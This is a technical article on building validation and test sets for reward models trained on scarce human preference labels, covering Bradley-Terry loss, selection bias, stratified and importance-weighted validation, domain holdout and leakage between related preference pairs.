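# Designing validation sets when labelled reward or preference data are scarce

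## Learning rewards from few labels, and what held-out labels are for

Developers train a reward model on human judgements so that it can score how good a response or behaviour is. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an AI system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. The system that acts is called the policy, and one complete run on a task is an episode. In a video game the score can supply the reward, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write a suitable formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings could give a high reward to behaviour that isn't what the person wanted. They instead asked people to compare short clips of behaviour,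 fitted a reward function to the answers, and trained the policy on that function.

Language model developers adopted the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT. Contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy was then trained to produce responses with higher predicted scores. Developers now also use reward models to rerank candidate responses, filter data and evaluate systems automatically, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

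In each of these roles the reward model stands in for a person, so its developer needs to know how well it agrees with people on outputs it was not trained on. Checking this and training the model both require human labels. A developer with a million labels has enough for both, but one with only a few hundred has to take labels away from training to do the check.

### Two kinds of label, and why there are few of them

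A label can be a score for a single output or episode, such as a rating from 1 to 5, or 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. It can also record which of two responses, or two segments of episodes, a person preferred. The two items and their label form a preference pair. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, that it is common to train on preferences and keep ratings as supplementary information. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people than numerical scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning. However, a preference is only relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong.

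The time and money needed for a label depend mostly on who gives it. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips, so an experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited 143 people online to compare the movements of a delivery van on a grid. They discarded the data of 58 people who scored poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people at a cost of $2,145, or about $1.18 per usable label.

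Expert labels are harder to get. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Buyers have to book coding or mathematics work weeks ahead. Large public collections do not help much. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that only about 5.5% of the preference data from Arena, a public site where users compare language models, counts as expert. The paper's expert set had 3,547 pairs. Labels from a language model judge cost far less, but in the same paper they matched the original human labels only 68% of the time.

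### From a preference to a loss

Most reward models learn from preferences through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives to outputs A and B, the formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the lead of A grows. The loss on a pair, which training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

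loss = −ln P(preferred over rejected)

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and e^(−0.8) is 0.449, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1/1.449, or 0.690. If the person preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.690 = 0.371. If the person preferred B, which had a predicted probability of 0.310, the loss is −ln 0.310 = 1.171. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the training set, the labels the developer uses for fitting.

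A model that always gave both outputs the same score would have a loss of 0.693 on each pair, which is a useful baseline. On the human preferences that Knox and colleagues collected, the usual formula, applied to the true reward of each segment, had a loss of 0.62, and their alternative had a loss of 0.57. Losses on real human labels may therefore fall in a narrow range, and a small validation set has to distinguish candidates within that range.

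The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. That number can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out. Held-out preferences can show whether the model orders responses to the same prompt correctly, but not whether its scores for different prompts are comparable.

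People also make mistakes, and the plain formula gives a confident model a large loss for a single careless label. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random. In the example above, this lowers the probability of A from 0.690 to 0.671 and keeps the loss on any pair below about 3.0. The benefit of this correction seems to depend on the data. Knox and colleagues tried a similar one on their preferences and saw no improvement.

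### Stopping, choosing and estimating

A model with many parameters can overfit, meaning that it lowers its training loss by memorising peculiarities of the training pairs, including the labellers' mistakes. The training loss keeps falling while this happens, so developers check for overfitting with labels they kept out of training. They use these held-out labels for three purposes.

One use of held-out labels is to decide when to stop training. Training usually takes many passes over the training set, called epochs. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the standard procedure, which is to evaluate the model on a separate validation set after every epoch and end training when overfitting appears. *PrefMoE* (2026), which presents a method for learning rewards from noisy preferences, instead ran 10,000 epochs with 10% of the preference data held out, then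 kept the version of the model with the lowest validation loss.

Held-out labels can also help choose between models or between settings of the same model. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and averaged them. For each predictor, they held out 1/e (about 37%) of the labels and adjusted a penalty on large parameters until the validation loss was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. For a language model, Lambert's *Reward Modeling* suggests a held-out evaluation of 50 to 200 examples, which is small enough to run repeatedly while tuning.

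Lastly, a developer wants labels to measure how good the finished reward model is. These labels form the test set, which the developer uses once, after making every choice.

Using the same validation set to choose a model and to estimate the chosen model's accuracy saves labels, but the estimate tends to be too high. Suppose that two reward models each agree with people on 70% of all pairs, and that the random choice of validation pairs moves each measured score up or down by 5 points, independently and with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the developer picks the model with the higher score. That score is 75% unless both models score 65%, which happens one time in four, so the winner's average score is 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 65 = 72.5%. The extra 2.5 points are selection bias, which is how much a model's validation score exceeds its true score, on average, because the model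 was chosen for having the highest score. With ten such models the bias is almost the full 5 points.

Statisticians also call this the winner's curse. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) uses the term, and the study kept training, selection and evaluation data separate for this reason. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows that the bias grows with the number of candidates. With few candidates it is small, according to *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013). *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) finds that it is mainly a problem in small samples and becomes negligible once one model is clearly better than the others, so it is still a concern with 50 validation pairs. Early stopping also adds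 candidates, because training could have ended at any epoch, although neighbouring epochs produce similar models and so add less bias than the same number of unrelated models would.

In the calculation above, the two models were equally good, so the choice did no harm. But a noisy validation score can also lead the developer to choose a worse model. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. They tuned a classifier's settings step by step to lower its estimated error on held-out examples. The estimate kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted chance patterns in the sample.

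They also measured the bias on thirteen standard classification datasets. Choosing the settings on all the data before evaluating them understated the error rate by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. They also compared three practically equal classifiers, evaluating one with another biased procedure and the other two with an unbiased one. The first spuriously appeared significantly better. Most of these datasets had between 140 and 1,300 training examples, the range that matters here, but the classifiers had only a couple of settings to tune. The bias could well be different for a reward model, and we would expect it to be larger where a developer compares many base models, learning rates and stopping points.

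The same validation set can be used to decide when to stop training and to choose among candidate models, since both decisions only need the better candidate to score higher. The final performance estimate needs labels that were used for neither. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* follows this rule. It uses a public benchmark to pick which internal layer of a model to read the reward from, so it treats that benchmark as development data and never as evidence that the reward carries over to other data.

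### What the held-out labels have to represent

A clean test set gives an unbiased estimate of a reward model's accuracy only for outputs and judges like the ones in it. Before splitting any labels, a developer should therefore write down the evaluation distribution, which is the mix of tasks, outputs and judges on which the reward model has to be right.

The prompts in InstructGPT's preference data came from customers. Of these, 45.6% asked for text generation, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. Most of the outputs came from policies that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, and some came from policies already trained against a reward model. About 40 contractors judged the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues split the training, validation and test data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in more than one split.

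A change in the tasks, outputs or judges can make a good score irrelevant. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that general-purpose reward models underperformed on legal preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the source of the rejected responses determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. A model that has only seen good answers paired with obviously bad ones may fail to rank two good answers, and a validation set from the same source would not reveal this. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the policy to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. They did find that labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is reassuring about the policy, but it doesn't directly test the reward model.

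### An example with 240 pairs

A developer might have 40 prompts, 32 for chat and 8 for code, with four responses to each. An expert who compares every pair of responses to the same prompt would label six pairs per prompt, or 240 in total, with 192 for chat and 48 for code. The system's use will be split evenly between chat and code, so the labels overrepresent chat relative to the evaluation distribution.

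Suppose the developer holds out four prompts, leaving 216 pairs for training and 24 for validation. Each validation pair then accounts for 4.2 points of accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score), so two candidates whose true accuracies differ by 3 points will differ, on average, by less than one pair. Holding out 20 prompts makes the choice more reliable by raising the average difference to 3.6 pairs out of 120. But the candidates are then less well trained, because they have only half of the labels, and their ranking may change with the amount of training data. A large model that would win with 216 training pairs can lose to a simple one with 120. A separate test set leaves fewer labels for both training and validation.

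### Doing without a validation set

Knox and colleagues held out no human labels to decide when to stop training. Their reward was linear, a weighted sum of features of each move the van made. Under their own preference formula, the training loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so they kept the reward function with the lowest training loss over all epochs instead of the last one. They found no evidence of overfitting, but wrote that early stopping with a more complex reward should probably depend on validation loss.

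Their setting was also favourable because the researchers had written the true reward themselves and taught it to the labellers. They could tune the learning rate and the number of epochs on artificial preferences generated from that reward, and judge each result by how much true reward the final policy collected. Training sets of about 181 human preferences or more always led to a near-optimal policy. A developer who needs human labels because the true reward is unknown cannot use it in place of a validation or test set.

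Other stopping rules also need no held-out labels. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) ends a round of reward training when the training loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. For language models, the most common practice is to train for a single epoch, according to Lambert. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which describes a few thousand pairs of clips as a small training set, added noise to the inputs and penalties on the outputs to limit overfitting. These measures are easy to apply and may work well, but none of them shows the developer when it has failed.

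The developer with 240 pairs is in a considerably different situation from the one in which Knox and colleagues saw no overfitting. Even a linear scorer on a frozen language model has one weight for each dimension of the model's internal state, typically more than a thousand, and training the whole language model adjusts a billion weights or more. With so many weights and so few labels, the developer would find it hard to justify going without a validation set.

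## Making the validation set represent the conditions of use

The developer with 240 pairs still has to decide which to hold out. A random selection would overrepresent chat, as the labelled pool does, so a reward model that is good at chat and poor at code would score higher in validation than it would in use.

### Comparing the labels with the evaluation distribution

The developer can describe the evaluation distribution by listing the types of case and the share of use each will make up. If a version of the system is already running, the developer can estimate each task's share from logged prompts, without any preference labels. With 200 logged prompts, a share of about 50% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3.5 percentage points, which should be accurate enough.

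The developer can then draw up the same list for the labelled pool and see where the two lists differ. Simple measurements such as length help. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares six public preference datasets this way. HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful both collect preferences about helpfulness, but their average prompts have 565 and 162 tokens (word fragments) respectively, and their average preferred responses have 389 and 56.

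In the same study, Le and colleagues measured how much such differences can matter in weak-to-strong training, where a small model learns from the original labels and then labels further pairs for a larger model, the student. Three of the datasets were about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each one, they trained a model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on half of the training pairs, had it label the other half, and trained a student with 8 billion parameters on those labels. They did this for two model families, Llama and Qwen, with three random seeds. They then measured each student's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own dataset and, without further training, on the other two datasets in the same category.

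The results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 were as follows, in per cent of pairs ordered correctly.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's labels, plain loss | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Small model's labels, extra reward for confident predictions | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| Small model's labels, penalty for drifting from the pretrained model | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
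| Original labels, plain loss | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

A developer choosing between the first two methods on HelpSteer3 pairs would pick the plain loss, which leads by 3.8 points. On Anthropic Helpful, the plain loss trails by 6.6 points and does little better than chance. The small model's labels explain only part of the drop. Averaged over all combinations, a student trained on one dataset's original labels and tested on another dataset scored 5.2 points lower than a student trained on the test dataset's own labels.

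Validation pairs from the wrong dataset were still of some use. Le and colleagues chose the strength of the drift penalty by validation accuracy on HelpSteer3. That strength was the best or joint best of the three they tried in all nine comparisons they report, six of which were on datasets that the student had not trained on. Using HelpSteer3 validation pairs to decide when to stop the plain training early also raised accuracy on all three datasets. A mismatch may do more harm when a developer compares different methods than when they tune a single one, but this is a tentative reading of a few cases.

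Prompts, responses and judges all differed between the datasets, so the study can't show which difference caused the drop, as the paper acknowledges. For example, people made the comparisons in Anthropic Helpful, while the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4 ratings. The cause matters because most of the remedies below correct the mix of cases, and none corrects a change of judge.

### Stratifying and reweighting

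If there is money for more labels, the simplest remedy is to spend it on labelling more code prompts. Otherwise the developer must use the existing 32 chat and 8 code prompts. Drawing ten at random for validation would be risky, because the draw would contain no code prompts 7.6% of the time and only one 26% of the time. Stratified sampling, which fixes the number of held-out prompts of each type in advance, is safer.

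Suppose the developer holds out 8 chat prompts and 2 code prompts. The six pairs from each prompt stay together, for reasons given in the next section, so the validation set has 48 chat pairs and 12 code pairs. This is the same mix as the pool, so the developer still has to correct for the difference between the pool and the conditions of use.

Let p be the share of a type of case in the validation set, q its share in use, and L the model's average loss on that type. The average loss in use is the sum of q × L over all types. Multiplying and dividing by p gives

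loss in use = sum of q × L = sum of p × (q/p) × L

The right-hand side is the average over the validation set of each pair's loss multiplied by its importance weight, q/p. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for chat and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for code. The 48 chat pairs therefore have a total weight of 30, as do the 12 code pairs, which matches q = 0.5 for both.

The correction can change which candidate the developer chooses. Suppose one candidate is right on 80% of chat pairs and 60% of code pairs, and another is right on 74% and 70%. Without weights, the first scores 76.0% overall and the second 73.2%. With weights, the first scores 70% and the second 72%.

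The weights also make the score noisier, because it now depends heavily on 12 pairs. A single code pair moves the weighted accuracy by 4.2 points and a chat pair by only 1.0. To see how much precision this costs, assume that the losses on different pairs are independent and have the same variance, V. The weighted average is the sum of w × loss divided by the sum of w, where w is a pair's weight, so its variance is

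V × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)²

An unweighted average over n pairs has variance V/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

In the example, the weights sum to 60 and their squares sum to 48 × 0.391 + 12 × 6.25 = 93.75, so the effective sample size is 60²/93.75, or about 38. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of the accuracy rises from 5.9 to 7.4 percentage points. The real precision is lower still, because the formula treats pairs from the same prompt as independent when they are related.

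The formula also helps in choosing how many prompts of each type to hold out.

| Held-out prompts | Held-out pairs | Effective sample size | Pairs left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chat, 2 code | 60 | 38 | 144 chat, 36 code |
| 4 chat, 2 code | 36 | 32 | 168 chat, 36 code |
| 4 chat, 4 code | 48 | 48 | 168 chat, 24 code |
| 5 chat, 5 code | 60 | 60 | 162 chat, 18 code |

With only 12 code pairs, the effective sample size cannot exceed 48, however many chat pairs the developer adds. Returning four chat prompts to training lowers it only from 38 to 32. Holding out four prompts of each type gives a more precise score than the original split and uses fewer labels, but it removes a third of the remaining code pairs from training.

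A compromise is to weaken the weights by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) does this for training, and the same adjustment can also be used in validation. In the example, taking the square roots of the weights raises the effective sample size from 38 to 54 but reduces code's share of the score from half to a third.

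Recording the chat and code results separately is useful whatever weights the developer uses. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that choosing models by average accuracy can give considerably worse results than choosing them by accuracy on the worst group. With 12 code pairs, though, the worst group's score would be very noisy.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

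The same weights work in cross-validation, which divides the labels into parts and holds out each part in turn. Sugiyama and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss on every held-out example by q/p before averaging. They proved that when one example is held out at a time, the result equals, on average, the true loss in use of a model trained on one example fewer. The proof covers any loss function and training method, but it assumes that neighbouring examples are independent, that q/p is known and finite, and that the right answer for a given input is the same in the pool and in use. A change in the mix of inputs that leaves the right answer for each input the same is called covariate shift.

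They tested the method on artificial data by using it to choose one setting of a linear model. In a regression problem with 150 training points, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version, compared with 0.069 for the best possible choice. In a classification problem with 500 points, the difference was smaller, with errors of 13.2% for ordinary cross-validation and 10.8% for the weighted version.

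Their real data came from brain-computer interfaces, where a program classifies electrical signals that change from one recording session to the next. Each of the 14 datasets had 280 training examples, close to the 240 pairs in the running example. The weighted version chose a better setting in three datasets, by about one percentage point, and did equally well in the other eleven. This suggests that the method is safe at this size, but the gain may be small.

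Both *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) and *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) still present importance weighting as the remedy for the bias of ordinary cross-validation under covariate shift. Sugiyama and colleagues themselves warned that an unbiased estimate can still lead to a bad choice if its variance is high. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) points out that the ratio q/p varies widely where the pool has few examples. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) shows that the estimate can be skewed in small samples. Large weights are rare, so many samples contain too few of them and understate the loss, while an occasional sample contains too many and greatly overstates it. Fixing the number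 of prompts of each type removes this source of error for the types on the list.

Another way to reduce the variance is to use a control variate, a quantity whose true average is known. The difference between its sample average and its true average can correct the estimate. In *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017), adding a control variate led to better settings than weighting alone.

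None of this helps where a type of case has no labels. Suppose 10% of use will be translation, but the pool has no translation prompts. Then p is zero, the ratio is undefined, and there are no examples to weight. For this reason, Sugiyama and colleagues limit their method to regions with at least a small number of training examples. A weighted accuracy of 70% on chat and code would be compatible with anything from 63% to 73% over all use, depending on how the model does on translation. The effective sample size does not reveal the gap either, since it is still 38 if chat and code each make up 45% of use. The developer can find the gap only by comparing the list of types with the pool.

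### When few labels come from the conditions of use

The labels on the eight code prompts are the most valuable in the pool, both for training and for validation. If the developer trains on all of them, there is no way to check accuracy on code, which is half of the system's use. If the developer holds them all out, accuracy on code can be measured with a standard error of about 7 points, but the model has to learn about code from chat alone, and every candidate may be poor.

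In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that anyone with labelled data from the test conditions could train on them, which looks like a loophole in a benchmark, and recommended that researchers restrict access to such data. For a developer who wants a good reward model, training on them is a good option. The 5.2-point gap that Le and colleagues found gives some idea of how much labels from the right distribution can help in training, although their models had thousands of them.

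How to divide the code prompts depends mainly on what the developer needs to decide. Two held-out prompts give 12 pairs, and at 70% accuracy the standard error on code alone is 13 points. Four prompts reduce it to 9 points. Neither is enough to distinguish two learning rates whose accuracies differ by a point or two, so most of the code prompts should go into training for that kind of tuning. Holding out half of them is easier to justify when the candidates differ in kind, for example in their base model or training method. In the HelpSteer3 comparison above, the difference between two methods changed by more than 10 points when the dataset changed.

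Holding out code labels can also be a temporary loss to training, because the developer can retrain on all the labels once they have chosen a method and its settings. The final model should then be a little better than the validated one, but no code labels remain to check it or to decide when to stop training. The developer therefore has to fix the length of training beforehand.

### Holding out a whole domain

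If the system will be used on a type of case that has no labels, the developer can simulate this by holding out a type that does. They train on all the other labelled types, measure accuracy on the held-out one, and repeat this for each type. The average accuracy shows how well the training method generalizes to new types.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared this with two other ways of choosing a model. They used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons, and hid one domain at a time for testing. For each of nine training algorithms they tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They chose among the 20 settings by accuracy on

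- held-out images from the training domains, pooled together
- training domains that they left out one at a time, before training again on all of them
- held-out images from the test domain itself, which they called an oracle because a real developer would not have them.

For ordinary training, which minimises the average error, the test accuracies were 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9%. Leaving out a domain gave the worst result, even though it seems closest to the real task. But most of the difference comes from one collection, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between images and labels changes from domain to domain. Without it, the averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%, which puts leaving out a domain less than a point below the first method.

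The selection method also had a large effect on how algorithms compared on Colored MNIST. When models were selected with pooled validation images, an algorithm designed to ignore relations that vary between domains scored 51.8%, about the same as ordinary training. When they were selected with the oracle, it scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without a stated method of model selection.

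These results come from 2020 image classifiers with far more labels, so they are now mostly of historical interest for reward models. But the question they raised remained open. Three years later, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* used pooled validation data from the training domains to avoid leaking information about the test domain, but doubted that this was the best guide.

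Holding out a whole domain is a poor fit when the only domains are chat and code and the final model will train on both. Training on 192 chat pairs and testing on 48 code pairs measures how well chat preferences transfer to code. The result would probably be too pessimistic, and it could favour a candidate that transfers well over one that learns quickly from a few code examples. The method makes more sense for a developer who has labels for five or six tasks and expects a new one, though it still assumes that the new task will differ from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other.

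### Choosing representative examples by distance

Types of case describe examples only coarsely, because two chat prompts can have little in common. Some methods therefore represent each example as a point, such as a language model's embedding of the prompt, and split the data by the distances between points.

The Kennard-Stone algorithm, from 1969, is common in chemistry for splitting data into training and test sets. As the software guide *Kennard–Stone* describes, the algorithm first puts the two points that are farthest apart into the training set. It then repeatedly adds the point whose nearest training point is farthest away, until the training set is large enough. The remaining points form the test set.

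An algorithm that picks training examples far apart from each other spreads the training set well but biases the test. If five examples lie at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on a line, the algorithm first picks 1 and 10 for training, then 4, and leaves 2 and 3 for testing. Both test examples lie between training examples and close to one of them, while the unusual example at 10 can never be in the test set. If unusual cases are harder and occur in use, the measured error will be too low.

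SPlit, which Joseph and Vakayil published in 2021, instead chooses a test set to resemble the whole dataset. It minimises the energy distance between the two, which is twice the average distance between a point in one set and a point in the other, minus the average distance between points within each set. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The points that minimise it are called support points, and *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot* (2026) describes them as the best representation of a dataset by this criterion. The paper also mentions Twinning, a faster method by Joseph and Vakayil. Because the test set has few chance gaps or clusters, its average should be less noisy than that of a random sample of the same size.

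But SPlit reproduces the makeup of the labelled pool, including its faults. From the 40 prompts, it would again select about 80% chat, so the developer should run it separately on the chat and code prompts and then apply the weights. The usual standard error formulas also no longer apply to the score, because they assume random selection. And the distance between prompts may have little to do with difficulty. The choice between responses can be obvious for one prompt and subtle for another close to it.

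A developer can also use distance to make the test harder. *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance* (2022) compared random splits with splits based on dissimilarity, clusters and prior information, using 25 pairs of training and test sets for each, with 2,000 and 1,000 points respectively. Random splits gave the lowest error and the smallest spread, but their error estimates are accurate only if future cases will resemble the labelled ones. Otherwise they are too optimistic, though estimates from a split by clusters may be too pessimistic.

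### A validation set with more policies than the training set

The mismatches so far have mostly been in the prompts, but they can also be in the responses, as in a widely used dataset that OpenAI collected for its work on summarisation. People compared two summaries of the same Reddit post, each written by one of various policies or by a person. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports 47 different pairs of sources in the training split, 241 in the validation split, and 7 in a further validation split with news articles.

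The training split is also concentrated, with more than a third of its roughly 93,000 comparisons involving only one early model and the human-written summaries. The validation split includes many comparisons with base models not trained in summarisation, and with policies trained against a reward model to very different degrees.

Huang and colleagues trained reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which reached 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% accuracy on the validation split. Accuracy varied widely between the batches in which OpenAI collected the labels. The smallest model was right on 50.8% of the pairs in one batch, no better than chance, and on 77.1% in another. It was 14.5 points behind the largest model in the first batch and 2.6 points ahead in the second. The batches are poorly documented, so it is unclear how much of this variation is due to the policies rather than the posts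 or the labellers.

Huang and colleagues consider this split a great measure of generalisation, and it probably is for comparing reward models that have to judge many unfamiliar policies. The average accuracy is harder to interpret as accuracy in use, because its weights reflect how many comparisons OpenAI happened to collect for each pair of sources, and no single system produces that mix of summaries. A developer whose reward model will score one policy would do better to select the pairs that resemble that policy's outputs, or give them more weight, and accept the smaller effective sample size.

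## Keeping related labels on the same side of the split

In the splits so far, the six pairs from each prompt stayed together. If a developer instead shuffled all 240 pairs and held out a quarter of them, nearly every held-out pair would have others from the same prompt in training. The validation score would then partly measure how well the reward model had memorised those training pairs. This problem is called leakage. *Preference Leakage* (2025) uses a similar term for a different problem, a judge model's bias toward models related to it.

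### What a random split gives away

Suppose a pair is among the 60 that the developer holds out at random. It has no relatives in training only if the other five pairs from its prompt are all among the remaining 59 held-out pairs. The probability of that is

(59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) / (239 × 238 × 237 × 236 × 235) = 0.0008

The probability that a held-out pair shares its prompt with at least one training pair is therefore about 0.999. On average, it shares its prompt with 3.8 training pairs.

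Many of these related pairs share a response as well as a prompt. If the responses are A, B, C and D, and the held-out pair is A and B, then four of the other five pairs include either A or B. Under the random split, both responses in a held-out pair also appear in training pairs 88% of the time. If A beat C and D in training, it will probably beat B too, and a model can learn to favour A without learning what makes it good.

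Sometimes the training pairs determine the answer to a validation pair. A reward model gives each response a single score, so a model that has learned to put A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Suppose the expert's six comparisons of the four responses to each prompt fit a single ranking. The training pairs never determine the order of two neighbours in the ranking. They determine the order of the first and third responses, or the second and fourth, 57% of the time, and the order of the first and last 84% of the time. The average over all six pairs is about 33%.

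A lookup table that followed these chains and guessed otherwise would therefore score about 66% on the random split and 50% on new prompts. The 66% would be lower with real experts, who are less consistent, but it is still uncomfortably close to the 63% to 69% that Huang and colleagues' reward models reached on summaries. The leak also favours large models and long training, because both make memorising easier, so it can lead the developer to choose the wrong model or stop training too late.

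Related labels can also come from different prompts. Two prompts may ask for the same Python function in different words. Lambert notes that developers often make each turn of a long conversation into a separate training prompt, and warns that this needs care. Each later prompt contains the earlier ones, so a random split would put the same text on both sides. When people compare segments of episodes, two segments from one episode may show the same level of a game or even overlapping frames.

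### A leak measured on preference data

Direct measurements of leakage on preference data seem to be rare. One is in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), which corrects an earlier version of the paper. Kirin trained probes (small classifiers that take a frozen language model's internal states as input) to predict which of two replies a person had preferred in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

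For one probe, Kirin turned each pair into two rows, one with the difference between the two replies' internal states and one with that difference reversed. A random split of the rows put reversed copies of training rows in the test set, and the probe scored 84.5%. The corrected version splits the data by pair, and the probe scores 61.5%.

The other probe classified single replies. For 74% of the test replies, the training set contained the other reply in the pair, which followed the same conversation and had the opposite label. The probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, and was right only 21.75% of the time. When the split kept both replies in each pair together, it was right 54.9% of the time. Leakage can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. The earlier version had presented the low score as a finding about how the model represents preferences.

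The mirrored rows are an extreme case, because a mirrored row contains the same label as the original, whereas another pair from the same prompt has only a related one. The corrected version also changed the way long conversations were shortened, and it covers one family of models. We expect a smaller effect for the 240 pairs, but we won't guess its size. A developer who adds a copy of each pair with the responses swapped should always keep the copy on the same side of the split as the original.

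### Overfitting on shuffled comparisons

Related labels can also cause overfitting within training. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same response up to eight times.

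They solved this by processing all pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The model no longer overfitted, and its validation accuracy and loss improved considerably. Training also took less compute, since the model processed each response only once. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives another reason for averaging by prompt, which is that a prompt with nine responses would otherwise count six times as much as one with four. A developer whose prompts have different numbers of responses may want to average the validation score by prompt for the same reason.

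Ouyang and colleagues had split their data by customer, so memorising training responses could not help on the validation set. With a random split of pairs, memorising could have raised the validation score, and they might have missed the overfitting. Averaging by prompt changes only the training, so it does not fix a leaky split.

### Both, one or neither member seen in training

Biologists had met a form of this difficulty when making predictions about pairs of objects, such as whether two proteins interact. In *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, Park and Marcotte (2012) sorted test pairs by whether both proteins, only one, or neither appeared in the training pairs, then compared seven methods on yeast and human data.

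The scores differed significantly between the three kinds of test pair, often by a large amount, partly because some proteins appear more often in interacting pairs than in non-interacting ones. A method can learn this about a protein and use it to predict other pairs containing that protein, much as a reward model can learn that response A usually wins.

When Park and Marcotte split the data at random, both proteins had appeared in training for more than 99% of the test pairs. Among all possible pairs of human proteins, both had appeared in training for only 19.2%, one for 49.2% and neither for 31.6%. The usual score therefore applied to about a fifth of the pairs that a general method would face, so they recommended a separate score for each kind of pair.

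The mismatch is usually worse for a reward model. The policy writes new responses, so in use neither response in a pair has appeared in training. Under the random split of the 240 pairs, fewer than 1% of held-out pairs have two responses that are both absent from training. New responses can also answer either an old prompt or a new one, a complication that doesn't arise with proteins. With four responses per prompt, the developer has these options.

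| What the developer holds out | What is new in a held-out pair | Training pairs per prompt | Held-out pairs per prompt | Unused pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the six pairs | Only the combination | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| One of the four responses | One response | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two of the four responses | Both responses | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The whole prompt | The prompt and both responses | 0 | 6 | 0 |

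Holding out whole prompts is the right test for a system that will receive new prompts, and it uses every label. If the policy will only ever answer the same 40 prompts, the right test is to hold out two responses to each prompt, but this leaves two-thirds of the labels unused. A developer in that situation could still hold out whole prompts and accept a somewhat pessimistic score.

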